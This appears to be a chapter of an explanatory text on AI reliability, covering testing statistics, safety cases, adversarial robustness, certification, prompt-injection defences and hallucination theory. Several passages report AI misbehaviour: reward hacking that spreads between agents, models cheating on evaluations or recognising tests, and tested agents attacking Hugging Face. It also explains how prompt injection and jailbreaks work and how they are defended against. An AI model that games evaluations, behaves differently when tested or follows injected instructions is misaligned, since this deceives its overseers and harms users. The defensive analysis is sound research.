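Under the statistical rule of three, if a system completes 10,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.03%. At that rate, a system used a million times a day would fail about 300 times a day. The true rate may be much lower, but the test cannot establish that. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take three million trials without a failure. A single failure among the 10,000 would raise the limit to about 0.047%.

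The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to Rabanser and colleagues. Confirming this by testing alone would require one aircraft to fly for about 340,000 years without a catastrophe. Engineers instead test the parts and calculate the rest. If two independent control systems each fail with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per hour, both fail in the same hour with a probability of 1 in 10 billion. But if 1% of failures disable both systems, the probability of losing both rises to about 1 in 10 million, a thousand times as high. A second copy of the same language model is therefore a poor backup, because it has the same flaws as the first.

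The rule also limits what Waymo's mileage can show. Even if there had been no deaths in 270 million miles, the upper limit on the death rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, close to the average on American roads. The record is therefore strong evidence about injuries but much weaker evidence about deaths.

### When a clean record stops counting

The derivation assumes independent trials, but agents that see one another's work are not independent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Rejecting a cheat gave little protection once other agents had seen it. If the hospital tests its agents one at a time and then lets them share notes, it could miss a failure that spreads through a department.

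The bound also lapses when the use or the model changes, and it may never have held if the model can recognise a test. Suppose that the model recognises a share $q$ of the trials, makes no mistakes in those, and behaves in the rest as it does in ordinary use. Then only $(1-q)n$ trials are informative, and the limit becomes

$$p\lesssim\frac{3}{(1-q)\,n}.$$

If $q=99\%$, 10,000 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 3%. At a million uses a day, a 3% rate would mean 30,000 failures a day. Nobody knows the value of $q$ for today's models.

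Cheating can distort a test in the other direction, by making a model look more capable than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all the UK institute's capability evaluations. The US standards agency NIST warns that the problem may grow if more capable models find new ways to cheat. Testing can also cause harm, as when agents being tested attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

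### A review that found the evidence insufficient

Staged testing works best for failures that are common enough to measure and mild enough to correct. For catastrophes, developers have to argue from indirect evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses such evidence to argue that there is a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that its models pursue aims the company did not intend. In October, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident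 that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their main reason for reassurance will weaken as models become more capable.

The review also shows how far AI's institutions are from those of aviation, where a regulator can demand evidence that a company would withhold. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

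Incident reporting is at an early stage too. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, 121 of which an AI classifier rated severe. Nobody has verified the complaints or knows how many uses they came from, so they do not give a failure rate. A hospital can still use them to find kinds of failure it had not thought to test for.

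### Combining evidence in a safety case

Defenders of the engineering view reply that no single test has to show that a system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and supports each with tests, calculations, operating records or proofs.

Suppose the hospital shows that the assistant proposes a dangerous dose in at most 0.1% of answers, that its dose checker misses 1% of dangerous doses, and that nurses miss 10% of those that get through. If these failures are independent, a patient receives a dangerous dose at most once in a million answers:

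$$0.001\times0.01\times0.1=10^{-6}.$$

Testing that rate directly would take three million trials without a failure, while testing the three figures separately might take a few thousand. But an outdated kidney value in a patient's record could mislead the assistant, the checker and the nurse at once. If that happened in one answer in 10,000, the true rate would be about a hundred times the calculated one. A good safety case lists the assumption that the three fail independently as a separate claim, which the hospital can test by running the checker on doses that the assistant got wrong. A theorem about the gate could support another claim, about privacy.

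Anthropic organises its argument about misalignment in a similar way, under eight numbered claims. It calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" based on four arguments, each of which supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four can justify more confidence than any one alone, but the gain is smaller if they share a weakness. One such weakness could be that models recognise when they are being tested, and Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that this may be more common than it believes.

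Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that it is too early to rely on outsiders to audit such arguments. AI companies do not usually make standardised claims that anyone could clearly verify or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Pharmacists could find out by counting whether the hospital's figure of one dangerous dose per million answers is wrong, but it is much harder to say what observation would refute a judgement of "somewhat unlikely".

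## Can a model's answers be kept stable when inputs are changed?

A system that passes every test on ordinary inputs can still fail on inputs that someone has altered to make it fail. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make accurate image classifiers err by changing the pixels so slightly that people saw no difference. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Other networks often misclassified them too, including some with a different architecture or different training data. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy published the best-known case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A network classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence, but as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after they changed each pixel value by at most 0.007.

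Their explanation is that many tiny changes can add up because an image consists of so many numbers. VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, takes 150,528 numbers as input. Suppose that a score is a weighted sum of these numbers and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who changes each number by 0.007 in the direction that raises the score raises it by $150{,}528\times0.01\times0.007\approx10.5$. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by only $\sqrt{150{,}528}\times0.01\times0.007\approx0.03$. The chosen change is nearly 400 times as effective as a random one of the same size, so testing with random noise is unlikely to reveal it. A real network is not a single weighted sum, but a ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions, where the same effect occurs.

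### How large a stable network must be

A network's size limits how stable it can be. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a network with $p$ weights and $n$ training examples of $d$ numbers each. The labels contain some noise, meaning variation that nobody could predict from the input, such as disagreement between two radiologists about the same X-ray. If the network fits the examples so closely that its average error is below the noise level, it must have memorised some of the noise. The law of robustness states that its Lipschitz constant is then, with high probability, at least of the order of

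$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

A million examples ($n=10^6$) of 1,000 numbers each ($d=10^3$) give $nd=10^9$. A network with $10^7$ weights has more than enough to fit the examples, but its Lipschitz constant must be at least about $\sqrt{10^9/10^7}=10$. With $10^9$ weights, the bound falls to about 1. Fitting the examples smoothly therefore takes about $d$ times as many weights as just fitting them. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

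The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of some high-dimensional data, such as points spread evenly over a sphere. On such data, any function with a small Lipschitz constant is close to its average value almost everywhere. It is therefore very unlikely to match random labels. Up to constants, one fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ fits $n$ random labels with a probability of at most $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ weights can represent roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions. The chance that any of them fits is at most about

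$$e^{p}\cdot e^{-nd/L^2},$$

which is tiny unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. Solving for $L$ gives the law.

Bubeck and Sellke roughly estimate that a good robust classifier for ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, might need $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ weights. Networks trained for robustness on ImageNet had $10^8$ to $10^9$ at the time. Bubeck and Sellke call the reasoning behind this estimate highly speculative, partly because nobody knows the effective dimension of photographs, which is much smaller than the number of pixels.

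The bound depends heavily on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption and obtains a lower bound of the order of $\sqrt{n/p}$ that does not depend on the dimension. In the example with $10^7$ weights, this bound is about 0.3 instead of 10, which hardly restricts the network. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), researchers have also extended the law from squared error to the losses commonly used for classification.

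The law gives a necessary condition for stability, so a large network can still be unstable. A developer can avoid the bound by stopping training before the network fits the noise. If the hospital fine-tunes a model with 10 billion weights on 100,000 notes, $nd/p$ is at most 1 for any dimension up to 100,000. If the assistant is unstable, having too few weights is probably not the reason.

### Stable networks that training does not find

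Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, prove that training can produce an unstable network even though a stable and accurate one exists. They construct classification problems with the following features, for any architecture fixed in advance and enough data:

- Some network of that architecture classifies all the training and validation examples correctly.
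- Every network of that architecture is unstable. A single tiny change, to at most two of the input numbers, makes it wrong near several of the examples at once.
- A network of a different size is correct on all the examples and stays correct when they change slightly.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that a network takes two numbers as input. The first falls into one of thousands of narrow bands, and the right answer is "yes" in every second band. The second is a billionth higher whenever the answer is "yes". A small network cannot represent thousands of bands, but it can get every example right by using the second number. Changing that number by a billionth then reverses its answer. A network large enough to represent the bands could answer correctly without the second number.

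Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the standard method, which fixes the architecture and then trains, cannot solve these problems. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, cannot help because every network of the chosen size is unstable. They leave open the possibility of a cure, but only if the size of the network depends on the data. This agrees with the law of robustness, under which the number of weights must grow with the number of examples. Their second theorem is a non-computability result like that of Colbrook and colleagues.

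The first theorem is less general than the paper's abstract suggests. It proves that such problems exist but doesn't show that classifying X-rays or photographs is one of them. The number of examples it requires also grows very quickly with depth. For a network with one hidden layer of 99 neurons, that number must be at least a constant times $100^{3/2}=1{,}000$. For ten such layers, it must be at least the same constant times $10^{30}$, which is more than anyone could collect. The theorem doesn't cover smaller data sets, though they may still lead to unstable networks. The better network is also only slightly stable, because the changes it provably tolerates shrink with the fourth power of the number of examples.

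### Two ways to certify an answer

Certified robustness is a proof that a model's output stays the same for every change to an input up to a given size. Each proof usually covers only one input. A hospital could ask for such a proof for each X-ray that a network classifies.

One method calculates bounds layer by layer. Take a very small network with two inputs:

$$h_1=\rho(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\rho(x_1-x_2),\qquad z=h_1-h_2.$$

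The model flags an X-ray if $z$ is above 0.65. For the input (1, 0.5), $z$ is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. If each input can change by up to 0.1, $h_1$ lies between 1.3 and 1.7 and $h_2$ between 0.3 and 0.7, so $z$ is at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6. This bound is below the threshold, so it does not prove that the flag is stable. The flag is stable, however, because $z$ equals $2x_2$ for these inputs and never falls below 0.8. The bound is too loose because it combines the lowest $h_1$ with the highest $h_2$, and no single input produces both.

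A verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the range. If $x_1$ is between 0.9 and 1, then $h_1$ is at least 1.3 and $h_2$ at most 0.6, so $z$ is at least 0.7. If $x_1$ is between 1 and 1.1, $z$ is at least 1.4 − 0.7 = 0.7. In both cases $z$ is above 0.65, which proves that the flag is stable. The best verifiers combine such splitting, called branch and bound, with bounds that track how each neuron depends on the inputs. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that bounding methods can make "stupid mistakes" because their bounds are too loose, but that they work well in practice.

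The other method, randomised smoothing, needs no knowledge of the weights. It turns any classifier into a more stable one:

1. Add random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in the input.
2. Run the classifier on the noisy input and record the class.
3. Repeat this many times and output the most frequent class.

If that class has a probability $p$ above 1/2, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every change whose length is less than

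$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where length is the ordinary Euclidean distance and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. For $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst case. A change of length $r$ shifts the cloud of noisy inputs by $r/\sigma$ standard deviations. This lowers the probability most when the boundary between the classes is a flat surface at right angles to the shift. The probability then falls from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$, which is above 1/2 as long as $r$ is below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Because this is the worst case, the guarantee holds for every classifier, however large.

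A radius of 1.16 is small for an image. If the 150,528 numbers in a VGG-16 input range from 0 to 1, one of them can change completely within this radius. If they all change equally, each can move by only 0.003, less than one of the 255 brightness steps in a normal image file. More noise makes the radius larger but hides details the classifier needs.

In practice $p$ is estimated from a sample of noisy copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. If the model assigns the same class to all 100,000 copies, $p$ is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is about $3.8\sigma$. Getting the same result with a million copies would increase the radius only to about $4.3\sigma$.

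Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the radius formula in 2019, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, and applied it to ImageNet. Their classifier labelled 49% of the test images correctly with a guarantee that no change of length below 0.5 would alter the label. Earlier certificates had not worked for images as large as ImageNet's. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still calls randomised smoothing the most scalable certification method, but notes that each certificate takes tens to hundreds of thousands of runs of the model.

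### What verifiers can prove in 2026

Verifiers that calculate bounds from a network's weights compete every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the July 2026 results. In each of the main track's 3,373 tasks, a verifier had a limited time to prove that a network satisfied a property for every input in a given range, or to find an input that violated it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 tasks, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

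Some formerly hard problems are now routine. Three verifiers solved all 186 tasks about the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied in 2017. Four verifiers solved all 100 tasks that encode logic puzzles as networks, even though the proof that verification is NP-complete is based on such puzzles. The puzzles had at most 100 variables, and larger ones could still take too long to solve.

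The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, with 138 million weights. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the properties tested on it. Some of these properties allow a change to a single pixel, and others allow changes to all 150,528 input numbers (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Each proof covers only one range of inputs, so the 18 proofs don't establish how the network behaves in general. Transformers are harder to verify. The two in the competition's image-robustness test have fewer than 80,000 weights each and only two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component to make verification easier.

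Developers can also train a network so that its bounds are tight, which is called certified training. This makes proofs easier but reduces ordinary accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that classify small images, where "size of change" is the number of brightness steps by which every number may move:

| Image set | Size of change | Correct | Correct and provably stable |
|---|---|---|---|
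| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 2 of 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 of 255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1 of 255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so a hospital that wanted this kind of guarantee would have to accept many more errors on unaltered images. Some of the gap between the last two columns may be due to the verifier. For the first row, a wider network was correct more often (85.4%) but provably stable less often (60.3%), and the verifier timed out on 14.3% of its test images.

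Verifiers, like other programs, contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition, including the winner, gave at least one result that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round at every step, and Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that worked on one type of hardware but not on another. A certificate may therefore fail for an input very close to its limit, unless the verifier accounts for rounding.

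### From images to text

The hospital's assistant reads text, which has no natural measure of how small a change is. Changing "hypotension" to "hypertension" replaces one letter with two others and turns low blood pressure into high blood pressure. But "the patient cannot take penicillin" and "penicillin is contraindicated" share only one word and should lead to the same prescription.

Networks convert text into lists of numbers called embeddings, so a verifier can certify a network's behaviour within a small ball around a sentence's embedding. But that ball may not contain the embedding of any other sentence. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) therefore uses sets fitted to several paraphrases of a sentence. In an experiment on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, certification over a ball of radius 0.002 could not distinguish the behaviour of two parts of the network, but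 certification over the paraphrase sets could.

One of the competition's tests takes a similar approach. Its designers reworded sentences by changing letters, words or the whole phrasing, and drew the smallest box around the embeddings of each sentence's variants. They then asked whether a small network assigns every point in the box to the right class. The test uses two networks with about 4,000 weights each, one of them trained on medical queries. The property held for 418 boxes and failed for 662, even though the designers had trained the networks to resist such changes. Many points in a box correspond to no sentence, so a failure does not always mean that a real sentence can fool the network. A new paraphrase may also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The proofs also do not cover the much larger model that turns sentences into embeddings.

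Randomised smoothing can be adapted to text by changing words instead of adding noise. *CluCERT* (2025) hides some words at random, replaces them with words of similar meaning and takes a vote on the class. The hospital could use this in a filter that sorts patients' messages into urgent and not urgent. The certificate would guarantee that a limited number of word substitutions cannot change the result. If the list of similar words included "hypotension" as a replacement for "hypertension", this guarantee would be harmful, because the filter would be provably unable to distinguish the two.

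A certificate that a predicted class will stay the same does not directly apply to a model that writes free text, since two good answers can differ in every word. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* adds a classifier that sorts the model's answers, for example into harmful and harmless. The method can then certify that small changes to an image will not change the answer's class. This guarantee assumes that the classifier is right, and it does not cover changes to the accompanying text.

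Another certificate concerns jailbreaks, inputs designed to get past a model's safety training. A defence called SmoothLLM makes several copies of a request, changes some characters in each at random and takes a majority vote on whether the model's responses are jailbroken. It works against attacks that depend on an exact string of characters. The original guarantee relied on the assumption that such an attack always fails once $k$ of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes this assumption by allowing the changed attack to succeed with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$.

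Suppose that the random changes hit at least $k$ characters of the attack in 90% of the copies, and that $\varepsilon$ is 10%. Each copy then defeats the attack with a probability of at least $0.9\times0.9=0.81$. The chance that at least 6 of 11 copies defeat it is at least

$$\sum_{t=6}^{11}\binom{11}{t}\,0.81^{t}\;0.19^{\,11-t}\approx 99\%.$$

The calculation is sound, but it requires estimating $\varepsilon$ from attacks already seen. That estimate would not apply to a harmful request phrased persuasively in ordinary language, because such an attack doesn't depend on exact characters.

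Proofs about the weights of a full language model are not yet possible. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) comes closest in size. It takes a model the size of GPT-2 (a 2019 language model), replaces one mechanism inside it with a short program, and proves that this mechanism is robust for 1,280 specified prompts. The paper notes that this does not verify the unmodified GPT-2.

Rabanser and colleagues reworded requests to agents and found that language models are sensitive to wording even without an attacker. No current certificate covers every way a doctor might ask about a dose, so the hospital has to test many wordings and accept a statistical estimate of how stable the answers are.

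### Hidden instructions

Prompt injection is a different problem because a hidden instruction can add a whole paragraph to a referral letter, and a guarantee about small changes does not cover that. The assistant's output also should not stay the same for every version of a letter, because it should reflect the medical facts in it. ETH Zurich's course on reliable AI separates the two problems, placing certification under robustness and grouping prompt injection with privacy and the security of agents.

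The assistant is vulnerable because a language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of tokens. The assistant has permission to read records and book appointments, but the writer of the letter does not. If the assistant follows the letter's instruction, the writer gains the use of those permissions. Computer security researchers have long called this the "confused deputy" problem.

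StruQ and SecAlign defend against prompt injection by training models to follow only the instructions in a specially marked part of the input. This makes attacks succeed less often but does not rule them out. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) cites a report by the news site ITPro that OpenAI considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be "fully solved".

Other researchers assume that some injections will succeed and design the system to limit the damage. Let $u$ be the user's request, $t$ the untrusted text and $A(u,t)$ the list of actions that the system takes. The ideal property is

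$$A(u,t)=A(u,t')\qquad\text{for all } u,\,t,\,t',$$

so that no outside text can affect what the system does. It resembles the property of the hospital's gate, which prevented secret records from affecting what a user sees.

The hospital can come close to this property by using two models. Suppose a clerk asks the assistant to book a patient into the clinic named in a referral letter. The first model sees only the clerk's request and writes a short plan to read the letter, find the clinic and book the appointment. The second model reads the letter but cannot take any action, and an ordinary program accepts its answer only if it is one of the hospital's 12 clinics. The program then carries out the rest of the plan. An instruction in the letter to send the patient's record to an outside address provably has no effect, however poorly the models resist manipulation, because the plan was complete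 before the second model read the letter and contains no step that sends anything.

The ideal property still fails in one respect, because a malicious letter can make the second model choose the wrong clinic. But the attacker can cause only 12 outcomes, and the hospital can check in advance that none of them is dangerous. The guarantee is much weaker if the second model returns free text. A summary for a doctor could contain false information or recommend the drug that the letter promotes, even if the system follows its plan exactly.

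Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues developed a design of this type in *Defeating prompt injections by design*. Their system turns the user's request into a program, and untrusted text cannot change which steps that program contains. It also records where each value came from and checks a security policy before every action. The policy could allow the hospital to email a summary to the patient, but not to an address that appeared in the letter. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a system that also labels data, in this case by whether the source is trusted and who may see the content. It blocks actions that the labels do not permit. Both systems' guarantees depend on correct labels and policies. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) expresses definitions of security, and verdicts on particular defences, in a form that a computer can check.

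These designs work best when the user's request determines the steps. If the clerk asks the assistant to do whatever the referring doctor requests, nobody can write the plan without reading the letter. The hospital could have the clerk approve each step that follows from the letter, but then security depends on the clerk noticing a bad one.

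## Are false answers a statistical necessity?

A language model can hallucinate, meaning that it states something plausible but false, even when nobody has tampered with its input. In one trial, researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Hallucination is a good test of the view that reliability needs a theory of learning, because theorists have proposed a precise cause and a remedy.

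### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a calibrated model will produce falsehoods even under ideal conditions, in which every statement in the training data is true and the model generates statements without a prompt. The proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern, so nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. Calibration here means that if a model spreads, say, 20% of its probability evenly over a set of statements, that set makes up 20% of real text.

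Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20% of them concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else in the data. If someone removes one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining data do not contain that person's birthday. The next statement from the same source therefore has about a 20% chance of being new, by an estimate that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed. A calibrated model must give at least about that much probability to statements that are not in its training data. The data do not show which of 365 dates is right for a new person, so nearly all of these statements will be false, and the model hallucinates about 20% of the time.

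The theorem makes this exact. With a probability of at least 99% over training sets of $n$ statements,

$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\frac{\text{facts seen exactly once}}{n}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}.$$

This version gives no useful bound for birthdays. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the third term is 300/364, or about 82%, which is far more than 20%. The bound suits facts with a vast number of false variants, such as who ate what, where and why. A later version replaces the third term with 2/364 and the last with $(35+6\ln n)/\sqrt n$. With 100 million statements, a perfectly calibrated model has an error rate of at least about 18%.

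Kalai and Vempala say that hallucination is not inevitable. They find no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, or to invent article titles, since real titles usually appear many times in the training data. Models have invented titles anyway, so there must be other causes, perhaps including limited capacity. Further training can also reduce hallucination but make the model less well calibrated. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

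Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that a model that gives any probability to statements outside its training data will, with high probability, hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More data cannot prevent this as long as the model keeps producing new statements. But the proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for sums, because a model can learn the rule for addition and produce new statements that are all correct.

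### Generating is at least as hard as judging

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, obtain a more general result by comparing two tasks. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are random picks from the set $E$ of possible errors. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement as valid if it gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and otherwise rejects it. Let $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ be the share of items that it misjudges and $\text{err}$ the probability that it generates an error. Then

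$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta,$$

where $V$ is the set of valid statements and $\delta$ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the probability that the model gives to all the statements it accepts and the share that those statements have in real text.

To prove the inequality, let $a$ be the share of errors that the model accepts and $r$ the share of valid text that it rejects. Each half of the test counts equally, so $2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}}=a+r$. Every accepted error has a probability above $1/|E|$, so together the accepted errors have a probability of at least $a$. The model generates rejected statements with a probability of at least $r-\delta$. At most $|V|/|E|$ of that probability belongs to valid statements, because each rejected statement has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest belongs to errors. Adding the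 probabilities of accepted and rejected errors gives the inequality.

If a model can only guess at random on 20% of the items and judges the others correctly, $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is 10% and the model generates errors at least about 20% of the time, as in the birthday example. The inequality also applies to errors unrelated to rare facts. A program that predicts each word from the previous two cannot determine whether "she lost it and was completely out of" should end in "her mind" or "his mind", so it errs on such sentences at least half the time. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out letter by letter, counts correctly.

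Ordinary training makes $\delta$ small. If a model gave too much or too little probability to the statements it accepts, multiplying all those probabilities by a common factor would lower the loss, and gradient descent finds such improvements. This argument applies to base models, which have had only their first round of training on text. Vempala told Georgia Tech in November 2026 that hallucinations are inevitable because models are calibrated to a limited dataset, but the 2025 paper restricts the claim to base models. It points out that a system that answers from a database and a calculator, and otherwise responds "I don't know", never hallucinates.

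### Scores that reward guessing

Developers train base models further and could teach them to abstain at that stage, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a birthday therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average, more than the zero for abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave some.

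Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to announce the penalty in the question. The instruction names a confidence level $t$, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects to score

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p(1-t)>(1-p)\,t$, that is, when $p>t$. For $t=0.75$ the penalty is 3 points. At 80% confidence an answer is worth $0.8-0.2\times3=0.2$ points on average, and at 70% it is worth $0.7-0.3\times3=-0.2$, so the model should abstain. (The preprint prints a penalty of 2 for this case, which in fact corresponds to $t=2/3$.)

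If the question doesn't state the threshold, no model is best for every penalty. A model that answers when unsure scores better than one that abstains if the penalty for errors is small, but worse if it is large. When the threshold is stated, one model can adapt to every penalty, and an evaluator can check whether it does by comparing its error rates at different thresholds.

The version published in *Nature* in 2026, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*, centres on this proposal. Georgia Tech describes it as a call for "open rubrics", which show the model how its answers will be scored. *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, a guide to the study's code, describes a test of four leading models on the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark, with different instructions about abstaining. An experiment of this kind can show whether finished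 models respond to a stated penalty, but not whether training models to do well under such penalties would make them hallucinate less, which is the more important claim.

So learning theory has explained one cause of hallucination well. It has contributed less to the remedy, because the scoring rule follows from a one-line calculation of expected value, and some school examinations have long deducted points for wrong answers.

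Users cannot yet rely on a model's wording to spot a guess. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but hedging was still a weak way to tell right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### An argument that covers every model

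Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach a much more sweeping conclusion with the same kind of argument that shows the halting problem to be undecidable. List all the models under consideration as $h_0,h_1,h_2,\dots$ and all possible questions as $s_0,s_1,s_2,\dots$. Now define the correct answers by a function $f$ with

$$f(s_i)\neq h_i(s_i)\quad\text{for every } i.$$

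Each model $h_i$ on the list is wrong on question $s_i$. If the correct answer $f(s_i)$ also differs from the answers that all earlier models on the list give to $s_i$, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions. More training data does not help, because the list can include every model at every stage of its training.

The argument's weakness is that it defines the truth after the models' answers are fixed. It proves that no model is right in every imaginable world, but a hospital needs one that is right in the actual world. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They reply that any model that answers some question outside its training data will be wrong in some imaginable world, which is true, but the model need not be wrong in the actual one. They also accept that their general theorem does not apply to a model that can consult a database or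 other outside source.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, add that a model can fail on infinitely many questions and still fail rarely. Suppose question number $i$, counting from zero, comes up with probability $1/2^{i+1}$. A model that fails on every question from number 30 onwards then has about a one in a billion chance of failing. They prove that enough correct training data can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small, whatever the correct answers are. Their proof uses a program that memorises its training examples, and it would need more than $10^{29}$ of them for questions of up to 20 characters from an alphabet of 30. The result therefore refutes the claim of inevitability but doesn't offer a practical method.

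### The consistent reasoning paradox

A subtler theorem concerns questions that have several equivalent wordings. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) uses a dosing problem. A patient needs a total dose of 1, in the shortest total time, from two chemotherapy treatments that deliver $a_1$ and $a_2$ per second. The answer is to use only the faster treatment, so with rates of 1/10 and 1/2 the patient receives the second treatment for two seconds.

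A question can describe a rate in many ways, such as with a computer program that prints better and better approximations of it. If every problem comes in one fixed wording, there is an AI that always answers correctly. But an AI that accepts every equivalent wording and always answers will be wrong infinitely often, however much time and memory it has. As in the theorem of Colbrook and colleagues, the AI can never read enough digits to be sure that two rates are equal. No separate checker can detect all these errors, even if it uses random numbers and only has to be right more than half the time.

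An AI can again avoid false answers by abstaining. It can compare the digits for a set number of minutes, answer with a proof if it finds a difference, and otherwise respond "I don't know". Given enough time, it will solve every problem in which the rates differ. It must have a time limit, because no program can recognise in general which problems it will never solve. Abstaining has a drawback, as Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem about accurate and trusted systems also showed, but here the drawback is small. If two rates agree to 20 digits, choosing the slower treatment makes no noticeable difference to the total time. Like the other difficulties with continuous quantities, the paradox disappears when a record gives both rates as rounded numbers.

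### Conformal prediction

Instead of one answer or none, a model can offer a short list of answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. The standard method is conformal prediction, which works with any model. The hospital could apply it to dose questions as follows:

1. It collects 999 past questions for which a pharmacist has confirmed the right dose.
2. For each question, it records a score equal to one minus the probability that the assistant gave to the right dose.
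3. It sorts the scores and takes the 900th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new question, the assistant lists every dose whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the assistant lists every dose that it gives at least a 15% probability. If three doses have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, it lists the first two.

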